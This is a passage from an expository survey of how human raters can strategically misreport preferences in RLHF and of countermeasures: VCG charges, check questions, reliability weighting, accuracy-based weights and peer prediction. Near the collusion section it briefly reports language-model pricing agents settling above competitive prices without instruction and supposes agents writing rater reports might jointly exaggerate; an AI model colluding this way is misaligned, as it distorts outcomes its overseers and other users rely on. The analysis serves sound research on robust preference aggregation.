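This exaggeration doesn't escalate as it did when raters set a number by the mean. Each rater does best by always choosing the answer they prefer, whether or not the others exaggerate. If every rater does this, the result is random dictatorship. The exaggeration is dishonest only under the Bradley–Terry definition of honesty that Kleine Buening and colleagues use.

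*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how consistently people answer the same moral question. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, 30 people in one study and 82 in another chose which of two patients should get a kidney. Some cases were repeated with the patients and their details in a different order. On controversial cases, people departed from their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time on average. On uncontroversial cases in the larger study, they gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. Treating a rater's choices as deterministic is therefore a good approximation for easy questions but not for divisive ones, where raters have more reason to exaggerate.

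### Why burying a rival still pays

The burying example seems to contradict this result. Its five raters always picked the output they preferred, yet the two supporters of A gained by falsely ranking C above B. The two cases differ in how the developer uses the fitted scores. Suppose first that the model only answers the three pairwise questions, each equally often, with the fitted probabilities.

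| | Honest reports | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A over B | 40% | 58% |
| Chooses A over C | 100% | 82% |
| Chooses B over C | 100% | 77% |
| Share of all answers that are A, B and C | 47%, 53%, 0% | 47%, 40%, 13% |

The lie makes A beat B more often, but it also raises C's score, so A loses to C more often. The two effects cancel out, so the model gives A exactly as often as before. But it also replaces some of its B answers with C, which A's supporters like least, so they would have done better to answer honestly.

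Further training pushes a chatbot towards the output with the highest score, so A's supporters get the output they want once A's score overtakes B's, however small the lead. Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse this use of the scores when they show that pooled training selects the Borda winner. The usual drift penalty softens the effect, but only slightly if the penalty is weak, which as before means a large $\beta$. If the starting model is equally likely to give either of two outputs, training raises the odds implied by their scores to the power $\beta$. The trained model therefore matches the fitted probabilities when $\beta$ is 1, but when $\beta$ is 10, odds of 2 to 1 become $2^{10}$ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1.

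Burying can also help a rater when the model keeps its fitted probabilities but is used on a different mix of questions than in training. If users only asked it to choose between A and B, the same lie would raise A's share from 40% to 58%.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooled comparisons don't contain enough information for a random dictatorship over whole outputs, in which the model would give each rater's favourite as often as that rater is drawn. Suppose half of the raters rank the outputs A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every comparison is tied, and nobody's favourite is B. If half instead rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every comparison is still tied, but nobody's favourite is A. A developer who sees only the pooled comparisons can't tell these populations apart. Recording who gave which label would solve the problem.

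Kim and colleagues instead estimate which population shares are consistent with the pooled comparisons, and use those estimates to choose how often to give each output. Their method caps how often a group can get its favourite output by lying, though it doesn't remove every reason to lie. The cap depends on the group's share of the population.

### What the lottery cost in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted feature weights to each person's choices in four datasets and calculated how much welfare an equal-odds random dictatorship would lose. The kidney data come from research by Boerstler and colleagues and a related study. In the food data, 19 people involved with a food-donation charity each made 45 choices between possible recipients. The trolley data come from Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a self-driving car should spare.

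The chatbot data come from the Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). The dataset contains over 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 people in five countries. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 people with at least 20 responses and reduced the differences between chatbot responses to 15 interpretable features.

| Data | Features | Average split between the two answers | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
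|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 83–17 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 15 | 80–20 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 7 | 76–24 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 20 | about 70–30 | 41.8% |

The losses are shares of the greatest possible improvement over a coin toss. In the trolley data, for example, the lottery achieved about 58% of that improvement.

The lottery loses less welfare when majorities are larger, which follows from the formula for impact. The lottery achieves a share of the best welfare equal to the average margin by which raters favour the better answer, weighted by how much each question matters to average welfare. In the chatbot example with three raters, both margins were a third, so the lottery achieved a third of the best welfare. In the kidney data, the unweighted average margin was 66 percentage points but the lottery achieved 84%, so the questions that mattered most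 must have had larger majorities than the rest.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the worst case for random dictatorship, an intense minority against a mild majority, did not arise in the four datasets. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on whether a feature should count for or against a recipient and differed on how much. This agreement can't be the whole explanation, because random dictatorship lost more on the food data than on the chatbot data, where people often disagreed about the direction too.

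The loss on the trolley data is the least certain. When the researchers held back some of each person's choices, the fitted weights predicted only 60% of those choices correctly, compared with 88% for kidneys and 75% for chatbot responses. Errors in the weights can make people look more divided than they are, which may have inflated the loss. A Bradley–Terry fit also gives larger weights to people who answer more consistently, so all four figures are calculated as if those people cared more.

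The study assumed that everyone chose honestly, so it measures how much is lost by using the lottery but not how much lying the lottery would prevent. It also doesn't report results for a majority vote on each question, which was the better of the two honest rules in the example with three raters.

The theory assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this by adding the square of each feature. The extra terms clearly improved predictions only in the kidney dataset, from 87.8% to 89.1%. If utilities really included the squares, choosing the model with the highest total welfare under the linear assumption would have reduced welfare by about 1% in the kidney dataset and at most 4% in the others.

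The other assumptions are harder to satisfy for a chatbot. The results hold exactly if the developer freezes the model's features and trains only a final linear layer, but full training changes the features as well. The developer also has to know roughly which questions users will ask. The theory covers choices between two options, so it fits a system that allocates kidneys or food much better than a chatbot, which usually writes a response from scratch.

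Votes and lotteries can also leave individuals worse off than a coin toss would. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to find the best model that keeps every rater above a chosen welfare floor. In the chatbot data, a few people accounted for most of the loss caused by such floors. But to set the floors, the developer has to know how strongly each rater feels, and a rater could gain by overstating the harm to them, as with MaxMin-RLHF.

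## Can charging raters for their influence keep them honest?

Votes and random draws don't account for how strongly each rater feels, so both can fail a minority with a lot at stake. A developer who can charge money can account for strength of feeling without giving raters a reason to exaggerate. The developer trains the model with the highest total reported reward, then charges each rater the amount by which their report lowers the other raters' total reported reward.

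William Vickrey described such charges for auctions in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended them to other group decisions in the early 1970s. Economists call the result the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG. In Vickrey's auction, the highest bidder wins the item but pays the second-highest bid, because that is what the item was worth to the person who would otherwise have won it.

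### Paying for the harm to others

In the earlier example, output a is worth 1/2 to both the brevity rater and the warmth rater, while output b is worth 3/4 to the brevity rater and nothing to the warmth rater. The developer sets the brevity rater's charge by comparing what the warmth rater gets from the winning output with what the warmth rater would have got if the brevity rater had not taken part.

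| | Honest reports | Brevity rater lies |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | a | b |
| Brevity rater's true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Warmth rater's reward if the brevity rater stays out | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Warmth rater's reward from the developer's choice | 1/2 | 0 |
| Brevity rater's charge | 0 | 1/2 |
| Brevity rater's reward minus the charge | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The lie still gets the brevity rater their favourite output, but it gains them only 1/4 and costs them 1/2.

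Honest raters may have to pay too. Without the warmth rater, the developer would have chosen b, which is worth 1/4 more to the brevity rater than a is. The warmth rater therefore pays 1/4 and keeps 1/4, which is better than staying out and getting nothing from b.

In general, let $s_j(x)$ be the reward that rater $j$ reports for output $x$, and let $x^*$ be the output with the highest reported total. Rater $i$ pays

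$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j\neq i} s_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} s_j(x^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on rater $i$'s report, so the rater can influence only the sum of their own true reward from $x^*$ and everyone else's reported reward from it. If rater $i$ reports honestly, the developer picks the output that maximises this sum, so the rater can't do better by lying, even if the other raters are lying.

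### Charges for a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning adds the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which isn't part of any rater's reward. Sun and colleagues handle it by treating the penalty like the preferences of one more participant, who never pays. Group $i$ has $w_i$ members, $v_i(m)$ is the average reward each member gets from model $m$, and $D(m)$ is the penalty. If $m^*$ is the model the developer trains, group $i$ pays

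$$p_i = \max_m\Big[\sum_{j\neq i} w_j v_j(m) - D(m)\Big] - \Big[\sum_{j\neq i} w_j v_j(m^*) - D(m^*)\Big],$$

with every size and reward taken from the groups' reports.

If the starting model produces the two outputs above equally often, and $\beta = 10$ as before, the charges are as follows.

| | Honest reports | Brevity rater lies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of b | 8% | 92% |
| Brevity rater's expected reward | 0.519 | 0.731 |
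| Charge | 0.012 | 0.436 |
| Reward minus the charge | 0.507 | 0.295 |

The same charge stops groups from overstating their size. If the brevity rater claims to be a group of three, and we again ignore the penalty, the reported totals are 2 for a and 2.25 for b. The developer chooses b and charges 1/2, as it would if the brevity rater had lied about warmth. A false size can change which model the developer trains without changing what that model is worth to the group's real members.

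Developers have little freedom in setting these charges. Sun and colleagues prove this for training methods in which a small change in the reports changes the model only slightly, including training with the usual KL penalty. Any other payment rule that makes honesty the best policy can differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The developer can add a flat fee or rebate, but can't charge less for influence. Among the rules that make honesty the best policy and never pay a group, this one charges the least.

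In practice, a developer can only estimate how much a group likes a model, for example by sampling its responses. If the developer's reward model for a group is never off by more than $\epsilon$, the group can gain at most $2w_i\epsilon$ by misreporting its preferences. The factor of 2 is there because the developer may overrate one model by $w_i\epsilon$ and underrate another by the same amount. For a group of seven and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 0.7, or 0.1 per member, on a scale where the best response is worth 1.

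### A demonstration on Llama-2

Sun and colleagues tested the charges on Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023. In one test, one group wanted harmless responses and the other wanted funny ones. In another, one group wanted summaries faithful to the source and the other cared about overall quality. The groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

The researchers trained a separate model on each group's reward model, blended the two models' weights in different proportions, and picked the blend with the highest total reward. One group then lied by either claiming to have more members or subtracting some of the other group's scores from its own, much as the brevity rater pretended to dislike warmth. Both lies raised the group's reward without charges, but once the charges applied, honesty left the group best off in every case.

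This demonstrates the theory more than it tests it, because the theory already guarantees honesty under the conditions used. No people took part, and the developer could find the best model exactly because it only had to search a small set of blends that stayed the same whatever the groups reported. Full training is harder because nobody can be sure of having found the best possible model.

### Other designs

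Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, let raters spread 100% across the possible answers instead of picking one. They show how easily one rater can distort a rule that takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose there are two answers, and one rater gives the first 60% while everyone else gives it 20%. If everyone reports honestly, the rule gives the first answer 33%. By claiming 87% instead, that one rater can raise the result to 60%, their true view, however many other raters there are.

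The proposed remedy is a VCG charge based on distance. The developer picks the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports, and each rater pays for how much their report increases the others' total distance from the result. Suppose three raters have these opinions and the developer measures distance by KL divergence, which here makes the result the average of the reports.

| | Honest report (60%) | Report of 100% |
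|---|---|---|
| Result for the first answer | 33% | 47% |
| Odd rater's distance from the result | 0.148 | 0.036 |
| Charge | 0.087 | 0.310 |
| Total cost to the odd rater | 0.236 | 0.346 |

The guarantee holds only if raters' dissatisfaction grows with the distance measure the developer uses. Park and colleagues offer a family of rules, each with its own matching distance measure. A developer who picks a rule because it seems fair is therefore also assuming that raters' dissatisfaction follows that rule's measure, and couldn't tell from the reports if this were wrong. Their experiments cover learning and combining reward models but not the charges.

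The closest recent work on ordinary pairwise comparisons is *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025). It fits a Bradley–Terry model to each person's comparisons and calculates VCG payments from the estimates. With $d$ features and $K$ comparisons per person, the most anyone can gain by lying is of order $d/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithms. If we ignore constants too, with ten features each person would have to make 10,000 comparisons to bring the possible gain down to 0.1. The bound doesn't grow with the number of people or options.

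Landolt and colleagues tested the method on a simulated electricity market, not on language models. The market pays households to change when they use their appliances. A Bradley–Terry fit can make consistent answers look like strong preferences, which would distort the payments, so the analysis has to assume the planner already knows how consistent each person is.

Most of the other work concerns advertising, where charging for influence is normal. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, object that VCG charges guarantee honesty only if the developer finds the exact optimum, which is infeasible for a language model. If training stops short of that optimum, an advertiser might gain from a false report that steers training toward a result the advertiser prefers.

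Their mechanism, MOSAIC, avoids training. For each user's question, the platform generates a list of candidate replies, and each advertiser scores them with its own reward function or language model. The platform then draws one reply, with odds that depend on each reply's total score and on how likely the platform's ordinary model is to give it. These odds are exactly optimal for the candidates on the list, so each advertiser does best by reporting honestly, even if the list is short and contains no very good reply. For a fixed list, the expected charge matches Sun and colleagues' formula.

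In 1,250 runs with Llama-2-7b-chat and two invented advertisers, 20 candidate replies were enough to nearly match the estimated optimum, as long as the model generating them was given descriptions of the advertisers. Advertisers gained on average, but an individual advertiser can still lose because a reply may suit it less than the platform's ordinary one.

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simpler auction that runs separately for each token, the word or part of a word that a model writes next. Each advertiser supplies a language model and a single bid. In one version, the platform averages the models' probabilities for the next token, weighted by the bids. Following Vickrey's idea, an advertiser pays only when its bid changes the token, and then pays the lowest bid that would have changed it. A higher bid always brings the text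 closer to what the advertiser's model would write, and the advertiser pays more when it does.

This auction assumes that each advertiser submits a language model that reflects its true preferences. Suppose an advertiser wants its brand name to come next 60% of the time and its rival wants 20%. If both bid 1 and submit truthful models, the name comes next 40% of the time. If the advertiser instead submits a model that always picks the name, still bidding 1, it gets 60% and pays about 0.15 on average. With a truthful model, it would have to bid 9 to reach 56%, and would pay about 0.56. Dütting and colleagues think it implausible that advertisers could usefully distort their models token by token. Soumalias and colleagues, however, consider the auction easy to manipulate once advertisers can choose which model to submit.

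| Design | What participants report | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A reward model and a group size | Honesty is best if the developer finds the best model |
| Park and colleagues | A probability for each answer | Honesty is best if raters care about the assumed distance |
| Landolt and colleagues | Pairwise comparisons | The gain from lying shrinks as comparisons increase |
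| Soumalias and colleagues | Scores for candidate replies | Honesty is best even with few candidates |
| Dütting and colleagues | One bid, plus a language model taken as honest | Higher bids buy closer text and cost more |

### One more training run for every group

To calculate a group's charge, the developer needs to know which model it would have trained without that group. With ten groups, this means eleven training runs instead of one. Charging 1,000 individual raters would take 1,001 training runs.

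Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Developers usually save intermediate versions of a model during training, and could use whichever of these suits the other groups best as the comparison. This takes almost no extra computation, but a group's own report affects which versions exist, so honesty is no longer strictly guaranteed. Sun and colleagues think this would be hard to exploit in practice. Alternatively, the developer could train each comparison model for only a short time. A group can't influence a model trained without its report, so reporting honestly is still its best strategy. But the briefly trained model may suit the other groups less well than the final one, in which case the charge is negative and the developer has to pay the group.

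The heavy computation comes from retraining, not from VCG itself. In *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, a 2026 paper on combining predictions from models that may be strategic, leaving out each of 50 models in turn takes less than 3 milliseconds on a small computer. MOSAIC also avoids retraining, since the platform only has to reweight the same candidate replies. A developer could use this approach with raters' reward models by choosing among candidate replies for each user, but would then have to run every rater's reward model on every candidate.

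### Rules that no charge can support

VCG charges can keep raters honest under rules that maximise a sum of rewards. Sun and colleagues note that they don't work for MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the worst-off rater's reward, or for rules that maximise the product of the groups' rewards.

For MaxMin, no other payment rule would work either. Suppose one rater's rewards are 0.5 for a and 0.375 for b. If a second rater reports 0.1 for a and 0.2 for b, the worst-off rater does better under b, so the developer chooses b. If the second rater instead reports 0.5 for a and 0.9 for b, the developer chooses a.

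With the other rater's report fixed, the second rater's charge can depend only on which output wins. If two reports led to the same output at different prices, the rater would always give the cheaper one. A rater who values a at 0.1 and b at 0.2 will report those values only if b costs at most 0.1 more than a. A rater who values them at 0.5 and 0.9 will report honestly only if b costs at least 0.4 more. No pair of prices meets both conditions, so a developer has to give up either the rule that protects the worst-off rater or the guarantee of honesty.

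### Raters who lie together

The honesty guarantee only rules out gains from lying alone, and two raters who lie together can both avoid the charge. Suppose two raters each value option a at 1/2 and option b at 3/4, and a third values a at 1 and b at 0. If all three report honestly, a wins by 2 to 1.5. If the first two both report 0 for a and 1 for b, then b wins by 2 to 1. Neither of them pays anything, because removing either one's report would leave a and b tied, so judging by the reports, neither has made the others worse off. Each gets 3/4 instead of 1/2, while true total welfare falls from 2 to 1.5.

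If only one of them had lied, b would still have won, but the liar would have owed 3/4 and been left with nothing. One rater with two accounts could carry out the scheme alone. The protection against groups overstating their size therefore works only if each group submits a single report.

If groups let AI agents write their reports, the agents might learn to exaggerate together without planning to. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, describes a similar case in which language models set prices for competing sellers and ended up above the competitive level without being told to collude.

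### Influence follows wealth

All of these charges rely on a unit of money being worth the same to everyone. Suppose the brevity rater is rich and values money only a third as much. Lying still gains them 1/4 in reward, but the charge of 1/2 is now equivalent to losing only 1/6 in reward, so they benefit from lying.

The developer could restore honesty by letting raters state their rewards in money. The brevity rater would then truthfully report 1.5 for a and 2.25 for b, and b would win by 2.25 to 2. The warmth rater would get nothing because the other rater has more money. Sun and colleagues limit this advantage by capping each rater's scores at 1, but then the honesty guarantee applies only to raters for whom the best output is worth one unit of money.

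Letting influence follow spending is hardly a defect in an advertising auction, where advertisers expect it, but it is a serious one in a chatbot that is supposed to reflect its users' values. Giving every rater the same budget of credits would help only if raters had something else to spend the credits on, since otherwise they would use them all to exaggerate.

### Charging people who expect to be paid

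Raters normally receive money for their work. Park and colleagues reply that a government regulating large models could impose the charges as taxes, or that a company could build them into raters' pay. The second idea fits the finding that a developer can add any flat amount. The developer could pay a rater a fixed fee and deduct the charge from it.

The fee wouldn't have to be very large. A rater's charge never exceeds what they claim to gain from changing the result, because otherwise the change would have lowered the reported total and the developer wouldn't have made it. If raters score outputs from 0 to 1, a fee worth one point covers any charge.

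But deductions produce useful reports only from people who care about the model. Someone who will never use it can collect the full fee by claiming to be indifferent between all outputs, which is an honest report under VCG. A developer who hires such people as contractors to judge which answers are accurate or clear would learn nothing from them. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points to older payment schemes for such judgments, including some that reward raters for agreeing with each other.

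## Can a developer detect dishonest labels or reward honest ones?

Charging for influence deters only people who care about the model and can pay. A developer who employs ordinary raters might prefer to collect labels as usual, then find and discard the dishonest ones. This can work on careless raters and some kinds of fraud, but the developer can't tell from a preference label alone whether it is false.

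### Why a liar can look like an honest dissenter

When the brevity rater pretended to dislike warmth by answering every question according to false weights, their choices had exactly the same probabilities as those of a rater who really dislikes warmth. With more labels, the developer could estimate the weights behind the answers more precisely, but still couldn't tell whether the rater holds them. Any statistical test that flags this dishonest rater 90% of the time will also flag an honest rater with the same weights 90% of the time.

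A developer who knew how common each kind of rater is could still make a good guess about whether a rater is lying. If 1 rater in 100 really disliked warmth and 9 more pretended to, 9 out of 10 raters who seemed to dislike it would be lying. But the developer would have to learn those numbers from the raters' answers.

An experiment can help detect dishonest labels, because honest raters have no reason to change their answers when the aggregation rule changes. A developer could split the raters into two groups at random, tell one group that their labels will be combined using the mean and the other that the median will be used, and compare the answers. The experiment in Valencia made a similar comparison between two ways of fitting a line. A difference between the groups would suggest how much lying the mean causes, but not who is lying.

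### Methods that treat disagreement as error

Crowdsourcing platforms often weight raters by their estimated reliability, using a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each item has one unknown correct answer and that each rater gives that answer with some fixed probability. The method first estimates the correct answers from the votes. It then uses those answers to estimate each rater's accuracy, recalculates the answers with more weight on the accurate raters, and repeats these two steps.

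Hao and Duan prove that this method rewards raters for joining the majority. Suppose five raters each start with an estimated accuracy of 70%, as if they had got seven of ten earlier answers right, and four of them say yes. If the fifth also says yes, the method estimates a 98.6% chance that yes is correct, and the fifth rater's estimated accuracy rises to 73%. If the fifth says no, the estimated chance of yes is still 92.7%, and the fifth rater's estimated accuracy falls to 64%. A rater who wants more weight therefore gains by saying yes, even if they believe the answer is no. Hao and Duan also construct a case in which one rater is always right, all the others are always wrong, and the method chooses the others' answer every time.

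When raters differ only in taste, the method still infers a correct answer. Suppose seven of ten raters always prefer the shorter response and three always prefer the longer one. The method concludes that the shorter response is correct, that the seven are nearly always right and that the three are nearly always wrong. It then counts a vote for the longer response from one of the three as evidence for the shorter one, because the opposite of what a nearly always wrong rater picks is probably right. The longer response would therefore do better if the three didn't vote.

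Removing outliers can do similar damage. Suppose a developer drops every rater who disagrees with the majority on more than 30% of items. This would remove an honest rater who disagrees on half of them. But a rater who only wants to change how the model talks about one politician can lie on the 2% of items about that politician, answer the rest with the majority, and avoid being removed.

Corruption-robust RLHF assumes that someone has tampered with a limited share of the labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite one method that allows for changes to both responses and labels, and others that allow only for flipped labels. These methods generally assume that the remaining labels come from a single reward function, so honest disagreement can look like tampering.

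A common technique is to discard the labels that fit worst. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons against B, discarding the worst-fitting tenth removes 10 of the 27 votes for B and raises A's lead from about 1 to about 1.5 in log-odds. This improves the estimate if an attacker planted those ten votes but distorts it if honest raters cast them. Strategic lying may also involve a large share of raters. When a number was set by averaging five raters' reports on a closed scale, four of the raters lied.

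### Check questions with known answers

A developer can also plant questions whose answers it already knows. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this on 90 people hired through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person chose the safer response in each of nine pairs of chatbot responses. Two of the pairs were planted questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

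The two checks were pairs of responses for which a reward model predicted the better one with near certainty. For half of the raters, the checks looked like the other questions. The other half saw the same pairs with an added instruction to pick a particular response.

| Type of check | Accuracy on other questions if the rater passed | Accuracy if the rater failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
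| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of check identified less accurate raters, and the disguised checks did so somewhat better. The differences are modest. Each rater answered only seven other questions, so 11 points is less than one question. Everyone was offered the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it made people more careful. One of the checks with an instruction told raters to pick the more harmful response, so a rater who kept to the original task of choosing the safer one would have failed.

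Adding more checks helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because raters who know that the developer can measure their accuracy more precisely can ease off until they are only just good enough to pass. If raters always worked equally hard, the chance of wrongly denying a careful rater the bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of checks, $n$. Liu and colleagues prove that if the developer wants to keep effort at the ideal level, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. Going from 25 checks to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

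These results concern raters' effort, not attempts to steer the model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), another study of contracts for preference raters, also assumes that raters do not intend to provide bad data.

Check questions might catch some strategic lies. To bury B, the supporters of A had to claim to prefer C to B, although all five raters really preferred B. A planted question comparing B and C would expose that lie. But Liu and colleagues advise using only questions with near-certain answers, because answers to a question that divides honest raters don't reveal who is paying attention. So a rater who exaggerates only on divisive questions will pass every check.

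### Working backwards from a lie

A developer who can predict how people will lie may be able to recover the truth. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) considers an economist who wants to know what guaranteed payment a person values as much as a coin toss to win one dollar. The economist offers a small sum, raises it until the person prefers it to the coin toss, and then pays out one of the person's choices at random.

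Someone whose true answer is 50 cents has a reason to wait for more. If they accept at 50 cents, they get either the coin toss or a sum they value equally, whereas waiting gives them a chance of getting a sum they like better. But each extra round in which they choose the coin toss makes it less likely that the economist will pay out their last choice.

If the chance of paying out the last choice is one minus the sum in dollars, the person does best by waiting until the sum reaches 75 cents. A more cautious person, whose true answer is 25 cents, might do best by waiting until about 59 cents. Because people with higher true answers hold out for higher sums, the economist can convert 75 cents back into the true answer of 50 cents.

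Working backwards from the reports doesn't work if people with different preferences tell the same lie. When the developer used the mean on a closed scale, the raters who wanted 0.1 and 0.3 both reported 0, so the developer could not have calculated which was which. Working backwards also requires people to lie in the way the theory predicts. The students in Valencia often misreported when it couldn't help them, so a developer who corrected their answers for optimal lying would have added errors.

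### When the facts come in later

Some labels concern facts that the developer will eventually learn, such as whether a road was congested. Hao and Duan proposed a rule for such cases in 2024 and extended it in May 2026. Worker $i$ reports the probability $s_i$ that the answer is yes, and the platform takes a weighted average of the reports. Once it knows the answer $p$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, it updates each worker's weight:

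$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\left(1-\eta\,(s_i-p)^2\right).$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how quickly the weights change. If there are several questions in a round, the platform averages the squared errors.

Suppose a worker believes that the chance of yes is $q$. Their expected squared error is

$$q(1-s_i)^2+(1-q)s_i^2=(s_i-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when the worker reports $q$. A worker who believes the chance is 60% expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 60% and 0.28 if they report 80%.

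Other ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage lying. Hao and Duan give the example of a platform that sets a worker's weight to 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes the answer is yes with 60% probability and reports 60% gets a weight of 0.5 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, for an expected weight of 0.3. Reporting 80% raises the expected weight to 0.6, because the report is then within 0.2 of the truth if the answer is yes.

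Hedge, a standard method for weighting forecasters, multiplies each forecaster's weight by $e^{-\eta(s_i-p)^2}$. Hao and Duan prove that it encourages exaggeration too. If $\eta$ is 1, a worker who believes 80% does best by reporting about 90%. But for five workers and 500 rounds, Hao and Duan recommend an $\eta$ of about 0.05 for their own rule, and at that value the best report under Hedge is only 80.5%. In their simulations with 50 workers, Hedge's average error didn't approach that of the best worker even over many rounds. The simulated workers probably exaggerated far more than was in their interest.

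Hao and Duan's own guarantee has a similar small gap. They assume that workers want the highest possible weight, but a worker's influence depends on their share of the total. Suppose four workers are certain the answer is yes and a fifth thinks the chance is 50%. The fifth worker's weight will count for more if the answer is no, because the others will have lost some of theirs. With the same $\eta$, reporting about 49% would give the fifth worker a slightly larger expected share in the next round than reporting 50%.

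The main benefit of the rule is that it finds the best worker. Its regret is the platform's total squared error minus that of the worker who turns out to have been most accurate. Over $T$ rounds with $N$ workers, the regret is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

With five workers, that is an average regret of at most 0.12 per round after 500 rounds and 0.012 after 50,000. In the worst case, the median's regret grows in proportion to $T$ even if everyone is honest, because one worker may always be exactly right while the median is always wrong. Dawid–Skene weighting has the same problem in its worst case, where the majority is always wrong.

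In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the weight by round 500. When the platform could ask only one worker per round, that worker's chance of being chosen was close to 80% by round 2,500. Hao and Duan suggest weekly rounds as one possibility, and at that pace 500 rounds would take almost ten years. The rule can also be slow to shift weight to a more accurate newcomer. If a newcomer starts with a tenth of an established worker's weight and has an expected squared error 0.1 lower, the newcomer is guaranteed only to overtake the established worker in weight within about 430 rounds.

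Hao and Duan also used the rule to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to identify whether radio channels were busy. They trained it over 20 rounds, each with 20,000 examples, on a dataset of about 500,000 WiFi transmissions. Their rule did best of the methods they tested, and the median came second. The "workers" were radio receivers whose estimates came with the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to the rule. The measure of success could also overstate the improvement, because it counted the questions that fine-tuning corrected but not those it made the model get wrong.

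The rule doesn't work for questions of value, because no later fact can settle them. In the 2024 version, *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, the developer releases the model and then learns the "realized" preference from its customers' experience. If 70% of customers prefer response A, a rater who personally prefers B will gain the most weight by reporting 70% for A. The developer gets a good forecast of what customers like but learns nothing about the rater's own values. The 2026 version uses physical measurements instead.

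Concentrating the weight on one person makes sense if that person is the best judge of traffic, but on a question of values it would come close to a dictatorship. The rule also assumes that raters want weight for its own sake. A rater who wants to steer the model could answer honestly for months to build up influence and then lie about the one subject they care about.

### Paying raters according to each other's answers

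Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each rater's pay depends on how their answer compares with other raters' answers. The simplest version pays for agreement, which gives raters with unusual views a reason to hide them.

Suppose raters can answer A or B, and nobody knows exactly how common each view is. The share who hold B might be 0%, 30% or 60%, with chances of one in six, four in six and one in six, so the average is 30%. A rater who holds B can rule out 0%, and their own view is some evidence that B is common. They should put the chance of 30% at two-thirds and the chance of 60% at one-third, so they expect 40% of their peers to report B.

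Suppose 30% of raters report B overall, but a rater who holds B expects 40% of their peers to report it. If the developer pays one unit for matching a randomly chosen peer, this rater earns 0.6 on average by reporting A and 0.4 by reporting B, so lying pays better. If the developer instead divides the payment by how common the answer is overall, reporting A earns $0.6/0.7=0.86$ and reporting B earns $0.4/0.3=1.33$, so honesty pays better. Raters who hold A also do better by reporting honestly, because they expect only about 26% of their peers to report B, which is below its overall share of 30%.

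| Rater's true view | Pay rule | Expected pay for reporting A | Expected pay for reporting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Plain agreement | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | Divided by overall frequency | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| A | Plain agreement | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| A | Divided by overall frequency | 1.06 | 0.86 |

Dividing by frequency works because it rewards answers that are more common than expected. Most people who hold a minority view know they are in the minority, but they tend to give a higher estimate of how many people share their view than other people would.

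Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, works without the developer knowing the overall answer frequencies in advance. It asks each rater for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. A rater's score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

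Suppose that 60% of raters hold B. Those raters predicted that B's share would be 40%, and the others predicted about 26%, so the average prediction is 33.5%. Reporting B earns $\ln(0.60/0.335)=0.58$, while reporting A earns −0.49. If B's share turns out to be 30%, both answers earn close to zero. Before the results are known, a rater who holds B can expect about 0.21 from an honest answer and −0.16 from a false one.

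Neither method helps if everyone already knows how opinion is divided. If polls show that exactly 30% of people hold B, raters learn nothing new about their peers from their own views. A and B then both pay 1 on average under the frequency rule, and both earn 0 under Bayesian truth serum, so raters lose nothing by lying. This could easily happen with well-known political disputes, where some raters may have strong reasons to lie.

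### Peer prediction for comparisons

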